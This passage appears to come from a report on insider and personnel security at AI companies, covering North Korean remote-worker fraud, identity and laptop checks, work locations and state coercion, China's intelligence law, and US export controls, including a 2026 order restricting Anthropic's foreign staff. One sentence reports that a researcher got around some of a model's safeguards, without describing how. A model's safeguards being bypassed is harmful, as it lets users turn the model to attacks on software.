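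AI companies are more visible as suppliers of tools used in the fraud. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write cover letters, solve coding tests and set up video-spoofing software, according to Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025). A take-home coding test is therefore weak evidence of who completed it.

### Checking documents and faces

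Identity proofing means establishing that a person exists and that the applicant is that person. Documents mainly help establish the first. Checking them exposes careless forgeries, especially when a company compares documents across hires. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes two employees of one company who submitted photos of Chinese identity cards. Both photos showed the same physical damage because they were of the same card.

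The FBI recommends asking for several documents, or a US passport, and using E-Verify, a government service that compares a new hire's details with official records. These measures make forgery harder, but a stolen identity can match the records, and an American who rents out their name has genuine papers. The FBI also advises calling former employers and universities directly, which exposes an invented career but doesn't catch an applicant who claims someone else's real one.

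Researchers are harder to impersonate than most staff. They have usually published papers, given talks and have former colleagues at rival laboratories, so an impostor would soon meet somebody who knows the real person. A junior software engineer or a contractor who maintains internal tools may have no such public record. An AI company should therefore expect impostors mostly in jobs like these, some of which give broad access to its systems.

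A live video interview is poor proof of identity, though it catches applicants who can't do the work or don't know their own résumé. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes accomplices who appear on camera while the worker blames technical difficulties and answers by chat or phone. Software can also replace a speaker's face or voice in real time. The FBI (2025) suggested asking applicants to wave a hand in front of their face, which may make AI-generated video malfunction. The test relies on a flaw that better software can remove, so passing it is weak evidence that the video is real.

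Impostors can also use recorded video of real people. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (November 2026) described hackers who played old webcam footage in fake meetings. They wanted cryptocurrency rather than jobs. Because a recording can't answer questions, they staged a technical fault early in the call. If a job candidate has a similar fault, the interviewer should reschedule the interview rather than finish it by text.

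The FBI also recommends saving images of the interviewee to compare with the person who appears in later meetings. This catches the most obvious problem, in which one person passes the interview and another does the work. It fails if the same accomplice or synthetic face appears every time.

### Handing over the laptop and checking where it is

The FBI advises companies to send equipment only to the address on the employee's identity document. Last-minute requests for another address then stand out. But the equipment can still reach a facilitator if the document is forged to show the facilitator's address, or if the facilitator is the person named on it.

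A safer approach is for new employees to collect the laptop in person from someone who compares their face with both their identity document and the interview images. This check would stop a worker in China who had no helper to collect the laptop, and one who had interviewed with a synthetic face that no helper resembled. It would still miss an accomplice who had also done the interview, and it would not prevent someone who had collected the laptop from taking it to a laptop farm or posting it abroad.

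Location checks catch workers who log in directly from abroad or through services that hide their location, but not those who use a laptop farm, because the laptop is in the United States. To detect a laptop farm, the company has to look for signs that somebody is controlling the laptop from elsewhere, such as unapproved remote-access software or an attached device that relays the screen and keyboard.

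Working hours are a weaker clue. In the investigation that IntelFusions describes, three suspicious accounts were busiest at midnight UTC, which is nine in the morning in Pyongyang but also late afternoon in California, when many engineers are working. The FBI tells employers not to rely on any single sign, and warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of accusing legitimate employees. Lists of suspicious names are especially unfair, because they block qualified applicants and can hurt the people whose identities the fraudulent workers stole.

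### Limiting early access and checking staffing agencies

Limiting new employees' access in their first months reduces what an impostor can take, though it doesn't identify one. Many companies give new accounts far too much access. At one company where a suspected North Korean reached onboarding, Material found about 400,000 files containing Social Security numbers. Any employee, or anyone with a link, could open 68% of them. The FBI advises companies to grant no access until the background check is complete. That would delay this exposure, but an impostor might still pass the check.

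A fixed probation period isn't enough either. According to the Georgia indictment, the two workers who took cryptocurrency had been in their jobs for about nine and 15 months, so a three-month probation would have ended long before the thefts. One had also recommended another member of the group, who was then hired. Companies could instead recheck identity before widening anyone's access, and give no extra trust to a referral from somebody they have never met.

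Staffing agencies can undermine all of these safeguards, because the company that grants the access often doesn't do the hiring. Prince used his own firm, Taggcar, to supply what it called "certified" IT workers, knowing that they were abroad and using false identities. The Wangs created shell companies with no employees. Checking an agency's registration, premises and other clients would expose many shell companies, but it wouldn't reveal whether an impostor had fooled an honest agency.

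The FBI suggests educating staffing agencies about the scheme, which is sensible but leaves the company dependent on the agencies' checks. A company can also verify the identity of every contractor who will receive an account, and require a new check before an agency substitutes anyone. This takes more work and makes contractors slower to bring on, which removes some of their appeal, but a contractor's account may give access to the same files as an employee's.

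### What one in-person meeting would change

Meeting someone in person stops them from using a synthetic face or a hidden prompter, and it rules out workers who can't leave China. But it removes most of the risk only if it involves more than a brief document check, because someone else can attend in the worker's place. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three Americans who had lent their identities to overseas workers. Two of them had taken drug tests for the workers, and either could also have shown genuine identification at a meeting and collected a laptop.

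A half-day, in-person technical interview with the future team would be much harder to fake. The stand-in would need the skills for the job and would have to keep attending meetings afterward, since colleagues could notice a different face or someone who didn't remember the interview. Someone who could pass for an AI researcher in person could earn far more by taking the job than by standing in for someone else. The interview would probably stop most impostors applying for research jobs. It would be less effective for routine contract work, where a stand-in needs to know less and may never meet those colleagues again.

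Nobody has measured this effect, and it applies only to false identities. An intelligence service that wants a frontier AI company's secrets can send a qualified person under their real name, and that person will do well at the meeting.

The direct cost of these meetings is modest. A company that hired 400 remote staff a year and spent $2,500 on a trip for each would pay $1 million. Clean-up cost Knoot's victims roughly $125,000 each, so the meetings would have to prevent about eight such cases a year to pay for themselves through avoided clean-up costs alone. A frontier AI company has a stronger reason to hold them, because losing one important research idea could cost it far more than $1 million.

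The bigger drawback of requiring an in-person meeting is that it limits whom the company can hire. An engineer in Lagos may wait months for a visa, and someone with a disability or a sick parent may be unable to travel at all. Extra steps also put off applicants who have other offers, and Fortune (2025) reports this concern about identity checks. Companies with offices in several countries can reduce the problem by meeting candidates at the nearest office or sending an employee to meet them. They can also require the meeting only for jobs that give access to research code, internal plans or model weights, and hold it later if someone hired remotely moves into one of those jobs.

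## Working from home, from foreign offices and while travelling

A company can verify an engineer's identity and still not know who else is in the room. Where someone works determines who can see their screen, who runs the network, how soon a colleague could step in, and which government can most easily pressure them. "Remote work" is too broad a category for judging these risks, because a flat in Toronto and a hotel in Shanghai differ in nearly all of these respects.

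### Five places to work

In the table below, a secured room is one that keeps out personal phones and unapproved visitors and contains only equipment that stays there.

| Place | Who can see or hear | Who controls the device and network | How fast staff can intervene | State with the most direct power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secured room | People the company admits | The company | Almost at once | The state where the room is |
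| Ordinary head office | Colleagues, visitors, cleaners, sometimes people outside the windows | The company | Minutes | The headquarters state |
| Foreign office | The same groups, plus the landlord's contractors | The company, over local telephone and internet lines | Minutes with local security staff, otherwise hours | The host state |
| Home | Family, flatmates, guests | The company controls the laptop; the household controls the router | Minutes for accounts, days for the laptop | The state where the home is |
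| Hotel | Hotel staff, other guests, hidden devices | The company controls the laptop; the hotel controls the network and the room | Minutes for accounts; the laptop may be out of reach | The state visited, including its border officers |

When employees work from home, relatives are the people most likely to overhear them, and a research idea could leak this way. In the winter of 2022–23, Tyler Loudon overheard his wife, who worked on mergers for the oil company BP, discussing the purchase of a chain of truck stops while the couple worked from home within 20 feet of each other. He bought shares in the chain, made $1.76 million and later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. US regulators did not accuse his wife of anything, but BP dismissed her.

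Home computers also run software that the employer didn't choose. In 2022 attackers used a flaw in a media program to break into the home computer of an engineer at LastPass, which makes a password manager. They recorded the engineer's master password and used it to open a company vault. LastPass said only four engineers had access to the keys the attackers needed. Restricting access is sensible, but it also narrows down whom attackers need to target at home.

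Hotels are less secure because strangers control both the room and the network. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky described a group that used the networks of luxury hotels in Asia to send visiting executives fake software updates containing spyware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that capable attackers can also reach devices left in hotel rooms. Cafés offer even less privacy. Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI had interviewed insiders at leading AI laboratories, told The Washington Times (2024) that some staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. He didn't say which laboratories they worked for.

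A foreign office can have the same locks and laptops as the head office, but the host state runs the police and most local staff have their families nearby. This can make it easier for the state to recruit insiders. A 2018 US indictment alleges that in 2014 Chinese intelligence officers gave malware to an employee in the Suzhou office of a French aerospace company, who installed it on a company computer. It also alleges that when foreign authorities warned the company, the office's IT security manager tipped off the officers. No US court has tried either man. The host state can also detain staff. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, a US firm that investigates businesses for clients, and detained five local employees. The last of them were released in 2025.

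Companies can usually close an account within minutes, wherever its owner is, but recovering a laptop from someone's home may require the person's cooperation, the police or a court order. A company can erase the laptop remotely only once the laptop connects to the internet, and erasing it doesn't affect photographs of the screen.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme for protecting algorithmic insights restricts where people work only at its top two levels, ISL4 and ISL5. At ISL4, staff can reach the relevant systems only from a few approved, fixed offices, which would rule out homes and coworking spaces, and they need approval for international travel. ISL5 forbids remote work on insights and may require some people to live on or beside the site. Among the experts behind the scheme, those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought costly physical defenses such as soundproof rooms were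 essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

### China's intelligence law and its reach

People who consider Chinese staff a special risk often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. A Canadian MP read out a translation of Article 7 in a hearing recorded on openparliament.ca: "All organizations and citizens shall support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence agencies". The article adds that they must do so in accordance with law. China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* summarizes another provision that lets intelligence bodies require any relevant organization or citizen to give necessary help.

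Sources disagree about whom this duty covers. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) says it binds all Chinese people everywhere. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's bulletin *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023) is more cautious, warning that the law may force Chinese nationals employed locally by US companies to assist. People who favor the broad reading also cite Article 10, which lets the agencies work abroad, but that article doesn't say that a citizen living in California has to help them.

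In 2018, lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, argued that China's National Intelligence Law did not apply to its subsidiaries and employees outside China. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that arguments about wording miss the point, because nobody in China can count on the courts to protect them if they refuse the security services. The wording isn't reassuring either. WITA's *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, a reprint of an analysis by Murray Scot Tanner, notes that authorities can detain people who "obstruct" intelligence work, and that the law doesn't distinguish obstruction from failure to help.

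Clarke's point is the most useful one for employers. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper published by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, describes the law as putting existing practice into writing. The Suzhou allegations fit that view, since they date from three years before the law. In practice, the risk depends on how the state could reach a particular person. Police could visit an engineer in Beijing at any time. To influence one in San Francisco, Chinese officials would have to use persuasion or money, work through relatives, or wait for the engineer's next trip home. A state's power to demand help is not evidence that any particular citizen would give it.

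### Secret orders in allied states

Democratic governments can compel companies too, sometimes secretly. Britain can give a communications company a technical capability notice, an order to maintain its ability to help with investigations. Neither the company nor its staff may reveal the notice without the government's permission.

Apple received a technical capability notice about iCloud, its online storage service. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so that Apple can't read what they store. Apple withdrew the setting for British users in February 2025. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials refused to acknowledge the notice for almost two years, until a tribunal confirmed that it existed on 19 November 2026. *Apple fights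 the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the government had narrowed its demand to UK users, and that Apple was challenging that version as well. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027.

This case is about customers' data, and Britain is not publicly known to have used the power to obtain model weights or research. A separate British law affects individual staff more directly, because it lets authorities demand a decryption key from whoever holds it and makes refusal a crime. If an employee holds the key for an employer, the demand normally has to go to a senior officer of the company, which partly protects junior staff. An AI company with a London office can reduce its exposure further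 by ensuring that nobody there can unlock the weights alone.

Apple could withdraw a product and challenge the order before independent judges, which an engineer facing Chinese security officers can't do. But the case has moved slowly, and a company could not recover research it had handed over before a ruling. The United States also has secret powers, such as using national security letters to demand customer records, and it can forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. To the French or Indian government, a researcher who moves to San Francisco comes within reach of a foreign state.

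### Borders, exit bans and relatives

US border officers can search a phone or laptop without a warrant. In January 2017, officers in Houston pressed Sidd Bikkannavar, a US-born engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to unlock a phone. He told them that it belonged to the laboratory, but gave them the code. Officers made about 47,000 device searches in the 2024 fiscal year, roughly one for every 9,000 arrivals. The rate for AI researchers could be quite different if officers select people by occupation or nationality. China issued rules in 2024 on how state security officers may inspect electronic devices, though its security ministry said that they would not target ordinary travelers.

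Travelers may also be unable to leave. In 2025 China stopped Chenyue Mao, a US citizen and banker at Wells Fargo, from going home, and said she was involved in a criminal case. Wells Fargo suspended staff travel to China. China has since widened the grounds for barring its own citizens from leaving. Rules in force since 15 September allow such bans for certain export-control and technology violations that could affect national security (Zhou, 2026, *China's new exit and entry regulation*). Someone who left a Chinese AI company for an American one might reasonably worry about being accused of such a violation on a visit home.

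China restricts foreign travel by some people who work for its AI companies. Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May, from anonymous sources, that top AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for overseas trips. By September, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news article relaying a later Bloomberg report, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. This is not a blanket ban, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many families it affects. The reported aim is to keep technology in China, but relatives who can't leave could also be used to put pressure on someone who has already moved abroad.

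The best-documented case of pressure through relatives involved a former Chinese official living in New Jersey. In 2017 Chinese officials had his elderly father flown from China to tell him that the family would suffer unless he returned. A Brooklyn jury convicted three men in 2023 for their part in the campaign, and President Trump later pardoned one of them. The officials wanted the man to return, but a government could use the same method to demand a training recipe. It would work just as well on someone who spends every working day in a secured room. It also doesn't depend on nationality, since an American may have a spouse or parents-in-law abroad.

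If someone threatens an employee's parents in another country, the company can't protect them, but it can promise that staff who report such threats will keep their jobs while it works out with the authorities how to help. Employees who expected reporting to end their careers would have good reason to hide threats, which would make the threats more effective.

### What companies have done about location

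Microsoft has run a large research laboratory in Beijing since 1998. In January 2024 *The New York Times* reported that the company was moving some of the laboratory's researchers to Vancouver, where they could use computing power and OpenAI's technology more freely. Moving certain work elsewhere is one way to keep a site open without giving it access to the most sensitive systems. That May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft had asked 700 to 800 people in China, mostly Chinese engineers working on cloud computing and AI, to consider moving to countries including the United States, Ireland and Australia. Microsoft confirmed that it had offered transfers and said it was committed to staying in China.

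Moving an employee out of China puts them beyond the immediate reach of Chinese police but doesn't move their relatives or change their citizenship. Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders, had moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders to Beijing, questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

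Microsoft also supervised engineers in China remotely while they helped maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems, the news organization ProPublica revealed in July 2025. The engineers had no direct access, so American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the commands for them. But many escorts knew too little about the systems to tell whether a command was harmful. Within days Microsoft said it had stopped using teams in China for this work. An AI company that supervises remote engineers could make the same mistake if it chooses supervisors for their clearance or citizenship rather than their technical skill.

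AI companies' best-known geographic limits apply to customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by entities from unsupported countries such as China, citing laws that could compel such companies to share data. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes how Anthropic then had to strengthen detection after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance were reaching its models through overseas entities and cloud services. By contrast, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed supplying the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

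Blocking staff logins from certain countries would have a similar weakness, because laptop farms defeat location checks.

Some organizations issue separate devices for travel. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Deloitte and KPMG had told some executives not to take their usual work phones to Hong Kong, and in 2025 that the European Commission was giving some staff basic devices for trips to the United States. A travel laptop holds only what the trip requires, and the company inspects or erases it afterwards. The laptop offers little protection if the traveler can still sign in to everything, because a border officer who gets the password can too. It is safer to suspend research access before departure and restore it only after a colleague has confirmed the person's return. Suspending access might have prevented Linwei Ding's last uploads from China, but only if Google had known he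 was there.

### Whether remote work raises insider risk

Working from home could plausibly increase insider risk. Security staff whom INSA interviewed during the pandemic mentioned isolation, personal stress, home internet connections and hastily adopted cloud tools. But most of the figures come from companies that sell security products, and they don't show that remote staff steal more.

DTEX Systems, which sells insider-threat software, reported 72% more "actionable" incidents in 2021 than in 2020 and blamed the shift to remote work, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the 'super malicious' insider*. Yet many people had already worked from home for most of 2020, so the shift can't easily explain the increase. Early in the pandemic, Threatpost cited a 47% rise in insider threats since 2018, but most of that period came before the lockdowns.

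Surveys of employees' security habits conflict. Help Net Security's *Employees abandoning security when working remotely* reports that Tessian, an email-security company, found 48% of employees were less likely to follow safe data practices at home. The Conversation's *Remote workers are more aware of cybersecurity risks than in-office employees* describes a study whose results favour remote workers. Both concern carelessness rather than deliberate theft.

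The most informative study, MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), combined two experiments in which employees searched for and collected sensitive information on live company networks. The 150 participants in 2018 worked on site, and the 150 in 2021 worked remotely. In both experiments, MITRE compared participants acting as malicious insiders with others who did the same task as part of their job. Most of the signs that distinguished the two groups worked for both remote and on-site staff, and most required data recorded on the computer rather than on the network. A company may therefore lose little of this evidence when staff work remotely on a company-managed laptop, but could lose most of it when they work on a personal computer. MITRE also advises against treating out-of-hours work as a warning sign unless it is extreme. The experiments can't show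 how often real employees steal information, because the researchers chose which participants would act as malicious insiders.

A single AI company couldn't tell from its own records whether remote staff steal more often than office staff. Suppose one office worker in 5,000 steals something important each year, remote staff do so twice as often, and the company detects every theft. It would still need about 115,000 staff-years in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 2,500 people in each group, that would take 46 years. Public cases can't answer the question either, because they are few and mostly involve office staff.

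### What changes when people come into the office

A company can still work out which risks an office changes. Working there removes the risks of being overheard by a spouse, using a hotel network and leaving a laptop in a rented room. It also makes unreported travel harder to hide and lets security staff take back a device before the employee leaves the building. If the office and the employee's home are in different countries, working there may also change which country's police can reach them during the day.

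An office also puts secrets where other people can see or hear them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers posing as temporary workers inside offices tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. 3M, which sells privacy filters for screens, sponsored the experiment. An engineer working from home doesn't walk past another team's whiteboard or hear about its results in the lunch queue. The recorder that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly hid at OpenAI also depended on executives meeting in a room that he could enter.

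Even a company's security equipment can let outsiders watch its staff. In 2021, attackers gained access to live video from customers of Verkada, which makes internet-connected security cameras. A camera aimed at a door helps show who planted a device, but an attacker who breaks into a camera aimed at a whiteboard can see the research on it.

Secured rooms avoid many of these problems by keeping phones out and admitting fewer people, but ordinary open-plan offices don't. If a company orders its researchers back to an open-plan office, it should also decide which teams need closed rooms and who may enter them.

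## Export controls and limits based on nationality

Under US export law, sharing certain information with a foreign colleague counts as exporting it to that colleague's country, even if both people work in the same building. Most AI companies had little reason to think about this rule until June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law to bar Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models.

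### How deemed exports work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export rules for technology with both civilian and military uses. Anyone who sends or carries a controlled item out of the United States is exporting it, whatever their citizenship. An American engineer who flies to Singapore with controlled files on a laptop may therefore need a license, although BIS makes an exception for unclassified files with sufficiently strong end-to-end encryption.

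A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. An email or a conversation can be a release, even five minutes at a whiteboard, and so can letting someone look at a screen or a machine if what they see reveals the technology.

U.S. citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum are not foreign persons under these rules. For everyone else, BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* says that the most recent citizenship or permanent residence generally decides which country's restrictions apply. An Indian who later becomes a British citizen is treated as British, even if they keep their Indian citizenship. The separate rules for military technology, known as ITAR, are stricter. They count every country where the person has ever been a citizen and any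 where they are a permanent resident, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

Under deemed-export rules, a company needs a license to share technology with a foreign employee only if it would need one to send the same technology to that employee's country and no exception applies. Published information and research meant for open publication fall outside the rules. In practice, most everyday knowledge at an AI company does too, because the government's control list has detailed entries for advanced chips but none aimed at methods of training language models. A researcher can usually explain a valuable training recipe to a colleague of any nationality without a license, so the rules do little to protect algorithmic insights.

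### Two engineers, two offices

Suppose an AI company is designing a chip whose design documents would require a license to send to China but not to Britain. A Chinese citizen with a temporary work visa joins the San Francisco office. Her colleagues can't show her the documents until BIS grants a license. If she gets a green card, they can show her the documents the same day, although her relatives, contacts and travel habits haven't changed.

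Another Chinese citizen, also on a temporary visa, works for the company's British subsidiary in London. The company can send the documents to London without a license, but showing them to him there would normally be a "deemed reexport" to China. If he became a permanent resident of Britain, he would count as British.

BIS also allows a subsidiary outside the United States to share the documents with a regular employee if it has effective procedures against diversion, gets a signed confidentiality agreement, and screens the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Under this rule, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access". The San Francisco office doesn't have this option, so the engineer in London could see documents that the company must withhold from the one in San Francisco.

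BIS's definition of substantive contacts includes continuing contact with nationals of an embargoed country, and BIS presumes that an employee with such contacts poses a risk. Read literally, the definition covers a weekly phone call to parents in Chengdu. Few Chinese citizens abroad would pass the screening unless the company treated calls home differently from, say, meetings with officials or payments from a Chinese employer.

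### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to the control list for the first time. BIS argued that weights were valuable because training a new set was much harder than obtaining a model's design, which was often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations. It did not cover models that anyone could download, and the threshold would rise as those models improved.

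A company needed a license to send such weights to any country. But the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, exempts deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country. The exemption doesn't depend on the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen in San Francisco could have read the weights without a license if they had a regular job at OpenAI or were a long-term contractor working full-time only for OpenAI, but not if they were a short-term contractor.

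BIS had recently been stricter about certain quantum and chip technology. It exempted most foreign staff from a license requirement, but not people whose latest citizenship or residence was in China or certain other countries. Most people already in their jobs on 6 September 2024 could keep their access. BIS chose not to use this nationality test in the weights rule four months later.

Companies never had to comply with the weights rule in practice. In May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the official in charge told BIS's enforcement staff not to enforce it. But the law firm Miller & Chevalier found that the rule was still on the books in mid-2026. Congress's auditor, the GAO, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of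 Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Pillsbury, another law firm, wrote afterwards that the framework remained legally in effect and that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. This mattered little for regular employees, because the weights rule exempted them.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

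The June order concerned Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public, and Mythos 5, a more restricted model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government. Officials worried that attackers could use the model to find and exploit software flaws.

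On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Reuters saw a copy, and Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports the stated reason, which was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

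Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees", inside or outside the United States. An ordinary deemed-export rule would have distinguished between a Canadian and a Chinese researcher, but this order treated them alike. It is less clear whether the order covered green-card holders. Lawyers who described the letter wrote of "foreign persons", a term that normally excludes them, whereas Fortune (2026) wrote of "non-citizen employees", which would include them.

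Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers that evening. Foreign engineers on its staff lost access to systems they had helped build.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the order was justified. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the chief executive had refused. Neither side accused an employee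 of anything. The order restricted foreign staff because of what outsiders might do with the models, so it is not evidence that those staff were a security risk.

On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter, which let selected organizations use Mythos 5 without a license and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter didn't mention Fable 5, so for the next four days a British engineer at Anthropic could work with Mythos 5, the restricted model, without a license but still needed one for Fable 5, which Anthropic had sold to the public. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

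### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department often sends private letters telling a company that it needs a license for a particular transaction. These letters typically concern shipments of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

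The legal theory was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Both depend on treating remote use of a model as a release of technology. But in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

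This dispute matters for companies that protect their weights by letting researchers work only through an interface. Under the older reading of the law, a foreign researcher who uses the interface does not receive an export, but under the reading in Lutnick's letter, every session could count as an export of the weights, and a company would need licenses for the arrangement that best protects them.

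The government could send a similar letter to any AI company. To avoid another complete shutdown, a company would need a record of which employees are foreign persons under export law and a way to suspend their access to one model without disrupting everyone else. Only the export-compliance team should have access to that record, because managers who can see it could use it when deciding whom to hire or promote.

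### The proposal to exclude foreign staff

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by The Information that administration officials had considered going further before the letter, by barring foreign employees of US AI companies from frontier models. Companies objected, and the idea did not appear in the executive order on AI that the president signed in early June. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), also drawing on The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully that staying ahead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

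Both accounts are secondhand, and no draft of the proposal is public. The proposal could have covered every non-citizen or only nationals of a few countries. At a company where most researchers are foreign, the wider version would stop much of the work.

Later government action has concentrated on customers and chips. Semafor reported that in late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to approved users. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced US chips through data centers in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new license requirements for those data centers and for chip shipments to several more countries. BIS (2026) also describes it as a rule about chips and servers. No publicly known rule has revived the proposal to exclude foreign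 staff.

### What discrimination law allows

Without a government order, an AI company that wants to exclude foreign staff has to comply with employment law. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its export rules don't regulate hiring. The rules may require a company to keep an employee away from certain technology, but they don't require it to reject the person.

Two federal laws matter most. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire, fire or recruit, but it protects only citizens, most green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, which includes ancestry and birthplace. It protects visa holders too, and covers working conditions as well as hiring. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that preferring US citizens is not in itself national-origin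 discrimination, but it can be if the employer uses citizenship to exclude people of a particular origin.

| Person working in the United States | Country under Commerce's export rules | Protection against citizenship-status discrimination in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in China | None; not a foreign person | Yes |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | None; not a foreign person | Usually; it can lapse if they don't apply for citizenship in time |
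| Chinese citizen with asylum | None; not a foreign person | Yes |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | No |
| Canadian citizen born in China, on a work visa | Canada | No |

Title VII protects all five people from discrimination based on their Chinese origin. Some federal courts also read the Civil Rights Act of 1866 as protecting non-citizens, including visa holders, from discrimination by private employers.

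Both main laws have exceptions for security. An employer may discriminate by citizenship status if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII lets an employer reject someone who doesn't meet a national security requirement imposed on the job under a statute or executive order. A company's own worries about espionage don't qualify. While Lutnick's order was in force, Anthropic could point to a legal duty to keep foreign staff away from two models, but a rival that chose to copy the restriction could not.

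Companies get into legal trouble when they apply export rules more broadly than required. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks placed unnecessary demands on green-card holders. The department also sued SpaceX that year, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and people granted asylum and had wrongly claimed that export law prevented it from doing so. The government dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. A job advertisement that says "US citizens only, because of export controls" is usually a legal mistake, since the controls treat green-card holders and refugees like citizens.

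### The argument for nationality limits

The best argument for excluding some foreign nationals is that their governments could coerce them, even if they are loyal to the company. Vetting can't show whether security officers will put pressure on a person's parents next year, and a company can verify little about someone's past in an authoritarian country. Citizenship is easier to establish. A company also can't recover a frontier model's weights once someone has copied them for a foreign state, so it may be reasonable to turn away many trustworthy people to exclude one who isn't.

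This argument supports a narrow rule much better than a broad one. A government could bar citizens of a few countries with strong coercive powers from the small number of jobs in which one person could help remove the weights. Most foreign researchers could carry on as before. The June order did nearly the opposite by covering all foreigners and ordinary use of the models.

Even a narrow rule would misclassify many people. A naturalized American with close family in Shanghai may be easier for China to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California, but only the Chinese citizen would lose access. Foreign services can also recruit people whom the rule doesn't cover, such as Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen convicted of acting as a Saudi agent at Twitter.

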